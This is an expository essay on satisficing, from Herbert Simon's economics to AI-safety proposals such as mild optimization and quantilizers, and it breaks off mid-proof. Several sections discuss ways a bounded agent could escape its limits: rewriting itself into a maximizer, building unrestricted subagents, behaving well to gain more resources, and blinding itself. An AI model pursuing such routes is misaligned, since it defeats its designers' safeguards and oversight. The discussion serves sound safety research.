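# Satisficing and bounded objectives for AI agents

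## Simon's satisficing and the case for "good enough"

An agent satisfices when it accepts an option that meets a set level, without looking for the best one. The social scientist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as an account of how people and other organisms decide when they cannot find the best option. The set level is the aspiration level, and later writers also call it the threshold or the satisfaction level. Someone who wants at least $280,000 for a house and sells to the first buyer who offers that much is satisficing.

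Simon wanted to describe minds that have to stop early, and his idea spread through economics, psychology and management. AI safety researchers, who took it up much later, want instead to know whether a machine that could keep improving its result would be safer if it stopped at "enough".

### The agent that Simon wanted to replace

Simon criticized "economic man", the ideal decision-maker of economic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as a hypothetical agent with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to work out which option gives the most utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome.

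Since an option can usually turn out in more than one way, the theory works with expected utility: the average of an option's utilities over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an option P that leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, however small the gain over the next best. If each euro is worth one unit of utility, a bet that wins €20 or loses €10 with equal chances has an expected utility of ½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0.

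The theory rests on a 1944 proof by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that an agent whose preferences meet three conditions will choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. First, the agent must be able to rank any two options, and its preferences must not form a cycle. Second, if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it must like some gamble between P and R exactly as much as Q. Third, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two it prefers. These conditions require the agent's preferences to be consistent, but they don't help it find the best option among a very large number.

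Simon objected that an organism following the theory must foresee every outcome of every alternative, attach a definite pay-off to each, rank all the pay-offs consistently and, in the usual version, know the probabilities as well. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these computations in any choice of real complexity. In chess, his favourite example, he estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he tried a satisficing procedure on two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

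Full calculation can even be wasteful by the theory's own standards. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize.

### How the rule works

Simon began by simplifying the pay-off. The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0) instead of valuing them on a fine scale, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. A chess player who follows this procedure picks out some clearly won positions, finds a move that seems to lead to one of them, and checks the opponent's replies. If a reply spoils the win, the player tries another move. If no reply does, the player can stop searching without checking whether another move also wins.

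The economists and psychologists Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, boil the basic procedure down to three steps. With Simon's provision for raising the level added, they run as follows:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine the options in turn and take the first one that meets the level.
3. If nothing meets the level within a fixed period, lower it and go on searching. If satisfactory options turn up easily, raise it for later choices.

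The third step, adjusting the level, matters more than it seems to. A fixed level can leave the agent with many acceptable options or none, and Simon admitted that his basic procedure guarantees neither that a solution exists nor that there is only one. Adjusting the level helps with both problems. When acceptable options are easy to find, the level rises until few pass, and when the search fails, it falls until something does. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) treats this adjustment as an addition to the stopping rule that secures a satisfactory option in the long run, though the search may pause without one in the short run.

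An agent that fails to find a good enough option can lower its aspiration level or widen the set of options it considers. Simon thought that organisms differ in how they mix the two responses, and he called an organism more persistent the more it relies on new options rather than lower standards. He also offered informal evidence that people look for new options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, at odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the alternatives he had listed and tried to invent safer ones.

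Richard Cyert and James March built on Simon's work in their 1963 behavioral theory of the firm. In their theory, a firm bases its aspiration level on its own recent results, its earlier aspirations and the results of other firms. When performance falls short, managers first look for a solution close to what they already do, then search more widely, and adjust the aspiration only if that fails too. Artinger and colleagues also report a study of news magazines whose publishers judged their performance mostly against their own past, and began to watch their competitors only when they came close to bankruptcy.

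Simon coined the word "satisfice" in a second article, published in *Psychological Review* in 1956, which shifted the focus from the chooser's mind to its environment. The article describes an imaginary organism whose only goal is to eat. According to *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, the organism can store only a limited amount of energy and needs some minimum to survive. It explores in search of heaps of food when its energy is below that minimum and rests when it is above. It needs no utility function or probabilities, and its survival depends as much on how food is distributed around it as on its own cleverness. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) later built a research program around this idea, defining rationality as a fit between the structures of the mind and those of the environment.

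An obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 for a house to $16,000, even if both prices were "very satisfactory" in 1955. Simon had two answers. First, the seller often has to accept or refuse the $16,000 before knowing about the $25,000. Second, if each further dollar matters much less than the last, a two-valued pay-off may be a decent approximation of what the seller wants. I think the first answer is better because it needs no special assumption about tastes and lends itself to calculation.

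### A house sale in numbers

Suppose a seller receives offers for a house one at a time. Each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and each costs the seller $2,000 in fees and delay. The seller wants as much money as possible after these costs.

Statisticians have solved this problem exactly. Ferguson and Klass, in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, give the solution: take the first offer above a price V, where V satisfies

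E[max(X − V, 0)] = c.

Here X is the next offer and c is the cost of hearing it. The left side is the average amount by which one more offer would beat V, counting offers below V as zero. V is the right price when that average gain equals c. With V at $280,000, one offer in five beats it, by $10,000 on average, so the average gain is $2,000, which equals c. The best policy is therefore to set a level and take the first offer that beats it. This policy has the form of Simon's rule, and only choosing the level requires optimization.

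The table compares this seller with others who face the same buyers.

| What the seller does | Offers heard (average) | Sale price (average) | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first offer | 1 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| Holds out for $260,000 | 2.5 | $280,000 | $275,000 |
| Holds out for $280,000 (optimal) | 5 | $290,000 | $280,000 |
| Holds out for $290,000 | 10 | $295,000 | $275,000 |
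| Holds out for $299,000 | 100 | $299,500 | $99,500 |
| Starts at $295,000, drops $5,000 after each refusal | 5.3 | $286,800 | $276,200 |
| Hears 20 offers, then takes the best | 20 | $295,200 | $255,200 |
| Hears 50 offers, then takes the best | 50 | $298,000 | $198,000 |

Full search gets the highest prices of any sensible policy but loses the extra money to the cost of searching. Even a seller who knows in advance that six is the ideal number of offers to collect ends up with about $273,700, less than a seller who carelessly decides to accept the first offer of at least $260,000. Any minimum from $260,000 to $290,000 leaves the seller at most $5,000 short of the optimum. But a seller who insists on $299,000, near the top of the market, loses most of the house's value to the cost of waiting.

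The seller who starts high and then lowers the price avoids that problem. They solve no equation and still finish within $4,000 of the optimum, though they need a rough sense of the market to choose the starting price and the size of the cuts.

Simon worked out a related case in an appendix. His seller has a deadline and no cost per offer. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing, so one can find it by working backwards from the deadline. With the offers above, a seller who must take whatever comes on the last day can expect $250,000, so on the day before, the seller should accept anything higher. That raises the expected price to $262,500, which becomes the acceptance price for the day before that. Simon noted that this calculation requires virtually complete information about the offers to come. A seller without it has to use what he called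 a "more bumbling kind of rationality", which means setting a high acceptance price at first, watching the offers and adjusting the price.

### When satisficing does well

The appendix and main text of the 1955 article diverge, and Artinger and colleagues trace two separate research traditions to them.

One tradition studies choice under risk, where the agent knows every possible outcome and its probability. If the agent also has all its options in front of it, satisficing is hard to justify, because the agent may pass over a better option for no reason. When the agent must search for options, however, the optimal policy includes a threshold. In the "secretary problem", a chooser sees candidates in random order, can rank them only against those already seen, and cannot go back. To maximize the chance of getting the best candidate, the chooser should let the first 37% go by and then take the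 first one who beats them all. The best of that early group serves as the aspiration level.

The other tradition deals with situations in which nobody can calculate the optimum, either because the problem is too large, as in chess, or because the agent cannot list everything that might happen. Artinger and colleagues call the second case uncertainty. They claim that in both cases simple rules with thresholds can do better than elaborate methods, even leaving aside the effort they save.

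They explain this by way of a standard result in statistics. The average squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains when a method's predictions are averaged over many samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. A method with many adjustable parameters can fit the true pattern closely, so its bias is low, but it also fits the noise in a small sample, so its variance is high. A crude rule has few parameters to adjust, so its variance is low. When data are scarce, this lower variance can more than make up for the added bias. Under pure risk, where the probabilities are known, the agent has nothing to estimate, so there is no variance to reduce and a crude rule only adds bias.

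The survey collects a good deal of uneven evidence, some of which establishes that people satisfice. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin had participants search through options for real money. Participants examined the options one at a time, switched to better ones as they found them, and stopped once an option exceeded their aspiration level. Almost all used-car dealers start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. They hold each price for a shorter time where there are more people and more rival dealers nearby, which suggests that they have adapted the rule to their market. This does not establish whether the rule earns them more than another would.

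Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 1997 that New York taxi drivers go home once they reach an income target for the day. This looks like a mistake, because a driver with a target works shorter hours on days when fares are plentiful. But Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs later found that hourly earnings are barely predictable, so a driver has little to gain from trying to pick the good hours. For most drivers, a fixed number of hours or a fixed income predicted the end of the shift better than two utility models did.

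Other studies compared the performance of simple rules with that of more complex models. In one, a rule counted the good and bad features of early-stage ventures and applied a cutoff to each count. It classified 83% of the ventures correctly, against 79% for a linear model. Marketing managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for a certain number of days will not come back. Across 60 datasets, this rule predicted future events better than logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method that had far more information to work with.

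These results favour simple rules, but some of the rules differ greatly from Simon's agent. A cutoff on the number of days since a customer's last purchase is an aspiration level only in a loose sense, because nobody aspires to it and no search ends when a customer passes it. Much of the evidence also comes from the survey's own authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that few studies test their models on new data, and that few theories of choice under uncertainty explain how people arrive at their aspiration levels. They also cite a comparison across 63 datasets in which simple rules lost their advantage as the amount of training data grew.

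Two of Simon's reasons for stopping early, scarce data and limited computation, become weaker as an artificial agent becomes more capable. Another, that some goods have no common measure, holds up somewhat better. An agent comparing jobs can set separate acceptable levels for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much climate a unit of prestige is worth. Still, anyone who wants a very capable machine to satisfice needs an argument that does not depend on the machine having limited data or computation.

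### Three things that go by one name

Before that argument can get anywhere, the word needs sorting out, because writers use it for agents that behave quite differently.

For Simon, satisficing was a rule for stopping a search. The agent examines options in some order and takes the first satisfactory one. Its choice depends on that order, and it never compares the option it takes with those it has not reached. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) applies the same rule to learning algorithms.

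Economists often put the threshold into the utility function instead. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) writes Simon's aspiration level x₀ in this way:

u(x) = 1 if x > x₀, and u(x) = 0 if x ≤ x₀.

A utility function of this shape gives the agent a bounded objective, meaning a goal it can fully meet, beyond which better outcomes add no utility. "Bring ten litres of water" is bounded, unlike "bring as much water as possible". But an agent with a bounded objective can still be a maximizer, with no rule for when to stop searching. Its expected utility is the probability of ending up above x₀, so it will prefer a 99.9% chance of success to a 99% chance. Artinger and colleagues observe that this is the same computation as in Karl Borch's 1968 model, in which a decision-maker does everything possible to avoid bankruptcy.

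In a third usage, common in discussions of AI, the agent accepts any plan whose expected utility exceeds a set level. The utility function may have no cap. The threshold applies to the average over a plan's outcomes, so a plan that usually fails can still exceed it if the plan has a small chance of an enormous result.

A small example separates the three. Let the level be 10, and let the agent have these plans:

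- a safe plan that yields 11 for certain;
- a mixed plan that yields 12 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 0, for an average of 11.4;
- a gamble that yields 40 or 0 with equal chances, for an average of 20.

An ordinary maximizer takes the gamble. Simon's searcher, in the strict version that requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, accepts only the safe plan. The agent with the capped utility function also takes the safe plan, because it succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.95 for the mixed plan and 0.5 for the gamble. If the safe plan is removed, Simon's searcher looks for further options or lowers its aspiration level, while the capped agent chooses the mixed plan and, if effort carries no penalty, will do any amount of work to raise 0.95 to 0.96. The agent with a threshold on expected utility may take any of the three plans and has no reason to prefer the safe plan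 to the gamble.

### Why AI researchers took an interest

Simon suggested that a survey of definitions of rationality might help in the design of computers. He had in mind machines too weak to optimize, whereas the worry in AI safety is about machines that optimize too well. That worry starts with the score the machine is optimizing.

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they give the agent a proxy, a score that approximates it. For example, a company that wants its assistant to help customers may train it on their ratings. The ratings usually reflect how helpful an answer is, but customers may also give high ratings to answers that flatter them without helping. This flaw does little damage as long as the agent chooses among ordinary answers. But an agent that searches all possible answers for the highest rating will find the flattering ones, because the ratings overvalue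 them.

Suppose there are 10,000 plans. A proxy scores nearly all of them correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 80, but it gives 100 to ten disastrous plans. A maximizer that looks at 100 plans drawn at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of those ten, and if it does, it will choose a disastrous plan. The chance rises to about 65% with 1,000 plans, and disaster is certain with all 10,000. Searching more plans makes disaster more likely, even though the proxy is right about 99.9% of them.

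Now suppose the agent examines the plans in random order and takes the first that scores at least 60. About 2,500 sound plans and the ten disastrous ones meet that threshold, so the chance of disaster is about 0.4%, however many plans the agent could have examined. The drawback is that a sound plan chosen this way scores around 70 on average, when 80 was available. That is a very good trade for a designer who does not know where the proxy fails.

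This is the strongest case for an artificial satisficer, and unlike Simon's, it becomes more compelling as the agent becomes more capable. But it depends heavily on the agent considering plans in random order. A threshold alone offers far less protection against a powerful agent that can choose which plans to consider first.

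## Why a threshold alone does not keep an agent mild

A threshold determines which results an agent will accept, but not how hard the agent works for them or which plan it picks when many would pass. AI safety researchers call an agent mild if it puts limited effort into its goal and does not search for extreme ways to meet it. *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the standard example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild agent would stop once the car was painted instead of continuing to work on the twentieth decimal place of its score.

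Designers can build "enough" into such an agent by capping its utility function or by letting it accept any plan whose expected utility exceeds a set level. Sceptics argue that neither method makes the agent mild.

### A capped goal still rewards certainty

Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility. But like the capped agent in the earlier example, this AI ranks plans by their probability of success, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance. The AI might add a second coat, then install cameras to check the colour, then buy more cameras in case the first ones are faulty. Each step makes failure slightly less likely, and the utility function doesn't penalize any of these steps.

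According to Arbital, an agent will use all the energy it can reach if, for every plan, it prefers another that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). Painting a car plausibly meets this condition, since the agent can always find something else to doubt, including its own memory of having checked. A weak agent would still do little harm because it has few ways to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, so the argument matters for agents that have many.

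Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add two points in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing against building superhuman AI. First, an agent may also have to defend its result, for instance by guarding a red car against anyone who might paint it blue. Second, an agent with many goals will keep pursuing more if even one of them can never be fully satisfied. A diver who runs short of air will fight to reach the surface but does not stockpile oxygen at home. If the same diver also wants to improve the world without limit, the two preferences together have no limit.

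A deadline addresses part of this problem. The goal "Have a pink car at noon tomorrow" gives the agent no reason to guard the car next year, though it may still take extreme measures before noon. The designers could remove the reward for extra certainty by having the agent treat every probability above 0.95 as equally good. The agent would then have a threshold on expected utility, which has a different weakness.

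### The acceptable plans include the extreme ones

Arbital grants that a 0.95 rule would at least permit mild plans, but a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also exceeds 0.95. The maximizer's plan will pass whenever any plan does, because no plan has a higher expected utility, so designers cannot exclude it by moving the threshold. If they raise the threshold from 0.95 to 0.999, they exclude only plans that succeed less often, which may well include the mild ones.

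The agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses among the plans that meet the threshold, and the threshold doesn't determine that. In *Defining a limited satisficer* (March 2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the satisficer "underdefined" because many pathological behaviours are compatible with the design. His example is an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could simply press the button. It could also write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction first, or send out a machine that turns the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these plans meet the threshold, and nothing in the design defines the "minimum" that people imagine a satisficer will do.

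One commenter on Armstrong's post defined a satisficer more fully, as having a measure of how desirable each option is, a threshold, and an order in which it considers options. A well-behaved satisficer considers them roughly in order of increasing effort and harm to others. If the task is to keep a room at the right brightness, it considers adjusting the curtains early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it will almost certainly never get to that option.

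This is Simon's stopping rule with the search order specified, and it is a better answer than any change to the threshold. But the order has to rank plans by harm separately from effort, as another commenter pointed out, because harm need not take much effort. "Make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" might be about equally hard for a sufficiently powerful agent, which would then take whichever came up first. Someone therefore has to specify what counts as harm, which people had hoped a satisficer would make unnecessary. A random order avoids the need to specify harm, but it protects people only if dangerous plans are rare among those the agent considers. Later theorems on power-seeking give some reason to doubt that they are.

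An agent with a threshold on its final plan could still contain dozens of small maximizers. Its reasoning has many steps at which it must choose something, and Arbital observes that taking the highest-ranking candidate is often just as easy to program as taking a random high-ranking one.

### Becoming a maximizer, or building one

Sceptics most often discuss one of the plans that meet the threshold, which is to get rid of the threshold itself. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. The agent can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It does not need to make more or keep counting. So far this looks like the mild agent that designers want.

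Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own code. Armstrong compares two futures, one in which an agent maximizes U and one in which an otherwise equal agent satisfices for U:

E[U, given a maximizer of U] ≥ E[U, given a satisficer of U].

Armstrong argues that a satisficer can expect at least as much utility if it becomes a maximizer, because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. So if the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. This can fail if other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers, but Armstrong treats that as a special case. He concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless someone finds very good criteria for banning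 this move.

The post's title is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. A commenter asked why a satisficer that already expects to do well enough would not stay as it is, and nothing prevents it from doing so. The inequality makes the rewrite acceptable but not preferable to the alternatives. To close this gap, Armstrong adds that the rewrite is the easier route if the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple. But an agent with only a threshold has no preference for easier routes, so this premise would give it a reason to choose the rewrite only if it also disliked effort.

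Laziness is a poor safeguard because a lazy agent may create another agent that isn't lazy. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who hates work and finds an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do it all. Arbital raises the same problem for any definition of mildness that counts only the agent's own effort.

The commenter BruceyB built a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to rewrite itself. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect

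½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which falls short. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9,

which is enough. So she rewrites herself before the toss.

Armstrong added the example to his post. Other commenters replied that Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a complete strategy at the start, including "refuse the first prize". Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans ahead would behave like a maximizer anyway. In Sally's case it would, because only the best strategy reaches 9. But one commenter noted that when several strategies meet the threshold, the agent can still choose among them as it did before. Sally also doesn't need to become a maximizer in general. She could become a satisficer whose threshold rises to 10 after a win. The example shows that an agent can defeat itself by applying one fixed threshold at every step, which is a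 narrower flaw than the post suggests.

### Approving one's own design and rejecting others

Two terms from the theory of self-modifying agents describe what a threshold alone lacks. An agent's way of deciding is reflectively consistent if the agent can approve building another agent that decides the same way. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines the stricter property: an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will *only* build successors or versions of itself that think similarly in that respect.

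A satisficer can approve either another satisficer or a maximizer, since it expects both to reach the threshold. In Yudkowsky's account, this makes it consistent but not stable. A paperclip maximizer's goal is stable because an agent with other goals would make fewer paperclips. Stability preserves a property whether or not the property is good.

Armstrong is harsher in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), where he denies that satisficers are even consistent, because in some situations they would rather become maximizers than stay as they are. The game show example explains the disagreement. An agent approves a satisficing successor if it expects that successor to reach the threshold. Sally expects only 8.5 from her own design, so she has to reject it. Armstrong also describes an agent with an upper and a lower bound that does not turn directly into a maximizer.

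An agent that cannot edit its code might still build another agent. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong remarks, "Satisficers can satisfice by creating a maximiser." He found it almost impossible to write a rule against such subagents, because nobody can say precisely what one is. A corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that sometimes communicate might count.

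A commenter objected that humans are powerful minds but cannot easily make subagents, and cited the difficulty of AI safety as evidence. The objection has some force, because a satisficer that doubts whether a maximizer it built would share its goal must count that doubt against building one. The plan may then fall below the threshold, so building a maximizer is acceptable only for an agent that can do it reliably. But someone replied in the same discussion that a world with one such AI would have many tools for building others, so this protection is likely to weaken over time.

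In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce an agent that stays lazy. They predict that even if developers spent heavily on training an AI not to overdo its tasks, the result would be a surface patch that would fail once the AI became capable enough to, say, cure cancer. They argue that "push on the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder". They base this on what they regard as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and they describe no experiment that tests it.

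### Preferring the plan that is surest to stay acceptable

Several commenters on Armstrong's 2011 post thought that a satisficer would have a reason to avoid gambles, and therefore not to become a maximizer. One compared 20 guaranteed paperclips with a gamble that has a 90% chance of yielding an unimaginably large number and a 10% chance of yielding none. A maximizer will probably gamble, but the commenter thought a satisficer would take the 20.

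Armstrong replied that both options have expected utility above the threshold, so his satisficer could take either. When another commenter suggested that it would choose the option that guarantees it will remain satisfied, he answered that it has no motive to remain satisfied and needs only an acceptable action now.

One could add that motive by requiring that future expected utility never fall below the threshold. Armstrong said that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold. The 9-paperclip agent, for example, is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, so its expected utility is exactly 9. That figure stays at 9 if the agent never looks, but if it looks, there is a 10% chance that it will find none and the figure will drop to 0. An agent that switches itself off is harmless but not much use. A blind one may be worse, since it has a reason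 to stop anyone from telling it the result. Armstrong reported that he had tried and failed to design a satisficer that would stay satisfied.

The requirement could instead apply to the actual number of paperclips, so that ignorance no longer helps. The agent would then prefer the plan most likely to yield at least 9. It would reject the gamble, as the commenters wanted, but it would also prefer a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it would keep checking endlessly, like the capped maximizer.

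### Charging the agent for effort

A more practical reply is to subtract effort from the agent's utility. One commenter on the 2011 post proposed that a maximizer has a utility function like p, the number of paperclips, while a satisficer has one like p − c, where c is the cost of the optimization. Such an agent stops when further optimization would raise c by as much as it raises p.

This does answer the argument from certainty. Suppose that a pink car adds 1 to the agent's utility and each check subtracts 0.0001. A freshly painted car has a 10% chance of not counting as pink, and each check halves the remaining chance of failure. The ninth check is worth 0.1/2⁹, or about 0.0002, so the agent runs it. The tenth is worth slightly less than 0.0001, so the agent stops after nine, with a failure chance of about 0.02%.

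Philosophers would hesitate to call an agent with the utility function p − c a satisficer. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, contrasts Suzy, who settles for the good enough because it gets her what she really wants, with Mary, who wants as much of the good as she can get but sometimes gives up the better option to protect something else she cares about. The agent resembles Mary. *We Are Optimizers* makes a similar distinction, saying that a genuine satisficer selling a house would stop searching at a good enough price even if the time saved had no further use. The label would not matter if the charge worked, but the agent is still maximizing. It will look for ways to keep p high and c low, and it will use more computation as computation gets cheaper.

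The way that takes the agent the least effort may be to have another machine do the work. Suppose that building one carries the same penalty as three checks, that the machine will make success practically certain, and that the machine's own effort does not count towards c. Building it leaves the agent with 1 − 0.0003 = 0.9997, whereas nine checks of its own leave about 0.9989, so the agent builds the machine. It makes the same choice if the penalties for each check and for the machine are a hundred times larger, since the machine then leaves 0.97 and the agent's best effort of its own leaves 0.9575. The agent does without the machine only when the penalty for a check is more than a fortieth of the car's value, and by then it will settle for a 5% chance of failure.

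Fixed limits on time and resources have the same gap. Some of the commenters favoured them as a way to limit damage, because people could run the machine for one session, see how it behaved, and start another if all went well. Others objected that a hostile machine would behave well in order to get more resources. Armstrong's post on subagents identifies a more basic weakness. An agent that must achieve X within a certain number of computer cycles can use some of those cycles to create a subagent that wants X and has no such limit. The charge or the limit would have to cover everything the agent sets in motion, which requires the definition of a subagent that Armstrong could not find.

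### Mild is not the same as low-impact

A designer might instead penalize the agent's effects on the world rather than its effort, since a maximizing subagent would have large effects whatever it is called. Armstrong thought such measures could keep subagents from having much influence, though the definition of influence might still have loopholes.

An agent that minimizes its impact is not necessarily mild. Arbital describes a low-impact AI that paints the car while trying as hard as possible to reduce its other effects to zero. If the measure of impact has even a subtle flaw, an agent optimizing that hard is likely to find it, just as a maximizer finds the flaws in any other proxy. A mild agent would reduce its impact to a fairly low level and stop, so it would be less likely to find such a flaw.

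Mildness alone does not guarantee low impact, because a mild agent might find a plan that takes little effort but fills galaxies with pink cars. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small, clearly achievable goal, a penalty on impact, and mild pursuit of both, so that each can limit the damage if another is flawed.

Armstrong tried to build the missing "minimum" into a design. Armstrong, in *Creating a satisficer* (2015), wanted an agent with goal u that would neither effectively help a maximizer of u nor effectively resist a minimizer of u. His scheme uses two other agents:

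1. A designer wants u to be high and some second quantity v to be low, but does not know what either of them is. It can act only by designing the satisficer, which receives the goal u afterwards.
2. A verifier wants v to be high and cares very slightly about u. It can veto the design.

The designer will not build a satisficer that raises v much, and the verifier will veto one that lowers v much. Since v could be almost anything, a satisficer that passes both tests should leave most of the world roughly as it was.

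The commenter jessicata doubted that this would protect people. If none of the candidates for v comes close to human values, the satisficer could destroy what people care about while leaving every v unchanged, for example by lobotomizing everyone. Armstrong answered that lobotomizing everyone would affect v, because a maximizer of v could control the world much more easily with nobody to oppose it. She replied that the satisficer could instead hand the world to an agent chosen by lottery, with the odds set so that agents that raise each v balance those that lower it. The *expected* value of almost every v would stay about the same, but an agent with inhuman goals would almost certainly take over. The exchange on the post ended without an answer.

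### Whether the dispute is about words

A commenter also objected that Armstrong assumed his conclusion in the 2011 post. He gave the satisficer the same utility function as a maximizer and added the threshold as an outside constraint, so of course the agent would be better off without it. The commenter compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants to maximize his money and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. If satisfaction is part of the utility function, the agent no longer has that reason to become a different agent.

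Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. He saw only "a linguistic debate" left, since satisficers tend to become maximizers under his definition and are maximizers from the start under the other definition. The commenter largely agreed.

They were right about those two designs, and changing the terminology would not fix either one. But their agreement does not cover Simon's searcher, which takes the first satisfactory option it finds. Another commenter raised this objection, adding that Armstrong's conclusion would still follow if the agent found easy options first and rewriting itself were easy. That part of the dispute is about how an agent generates its options, so redefining "satisficer" cannot settle it.

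Arbital's *Other-izing* treats finding a better rule as an open problem. The rule should suit an agent with limited resources and be at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable. For mild optimization, it also says designers should be able to adjust how hard the agent tries. It mentions the quantilizer as possible progress. A quantilizer chooses at random from a top fraction of ordinary actions, so it does not treat rewriting itself into a maximizer as just another acceptable plan.

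## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted source might take, keeps the best few per cent, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing. Unlike a bare threshold, the rule has a mathematical guarantee about harm the designer did not foresee.

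### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a proxy U and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives the probability that a trusted source would take each action. The source might be a person who already does the job, or a model trained to imitate people. The proxy scores the actions, and q is the fraction of the base distribution from which the agent may choose.

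The agent sorts the actions by U and, starting from the top, keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of them in proportion to those probabilities. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer takes a with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a scores above the cutoff, and Q(a) = 0 if a scores below it.

The action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. With q = 1, the agent imitates its source. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent turns into a maximizer that considers only actions the source might take.

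Suppose an AI has to cut a building's energy bill, and the base distribution describes what a human engineer would do. With q = 0.1, the AI chooses as follows:

| Action | Base probability | Saving | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the heating timers | 0.50 | €1,000 | 0 |
| Seal the windows | 0.30 | €2,000 | 0 |
| Replace the boiler | 0.15 | €3,000 | 0.5 |
| Shut down the ventilation | 0.05 | €10,000 | 0.5 |

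Shutting down the ventilation makes up half of the allowed tenth, so the quantilizer picks it half the time and the boiler option the other half. It saves €6,500 on average, compared with €2,050 for the engineer and €10,000 for a maximizer.

Simon's searcher can also be a quantilizer without anyone having planned it. The earlier agent that took the first plan to score at least 60 was in effect drawing at random from the top 25.1% of its 10,000 plans, with every plan equally likely under the base distribution. But a satisficer's designer fixes the score a plan must reach, while a quantilizer's designer fixes the fraction of plans to choose from. Raising that satisficer's threshold to 90 would let through only the ten disastrous plans and make disaster certain. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 always chooses from the top quarter of the plans, whatever their scores, so unlike a satisficer it always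 has a plan to choose, even if all of them are poor.

The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw many actions from the base distribution, score them, and pick at random from the top fraction q of the sample. This works if q is 1%, but the agent would need millions of samples to reach the best millionth. Designers would then want the AI to search for good actions directly, and would need another way to keep it close to the base distribution. One suggestion is to train a second system that bets, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the AI or from the base distribution. These difficulties are partly why LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum about rationality and AI, treats the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

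### The limit on hidden costs

Let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that the proxy leaves out. Taylor's main guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof takes three steps:

1. An action above the cutoff has probability exactly D(a)/q, and an action below it has probability 0.
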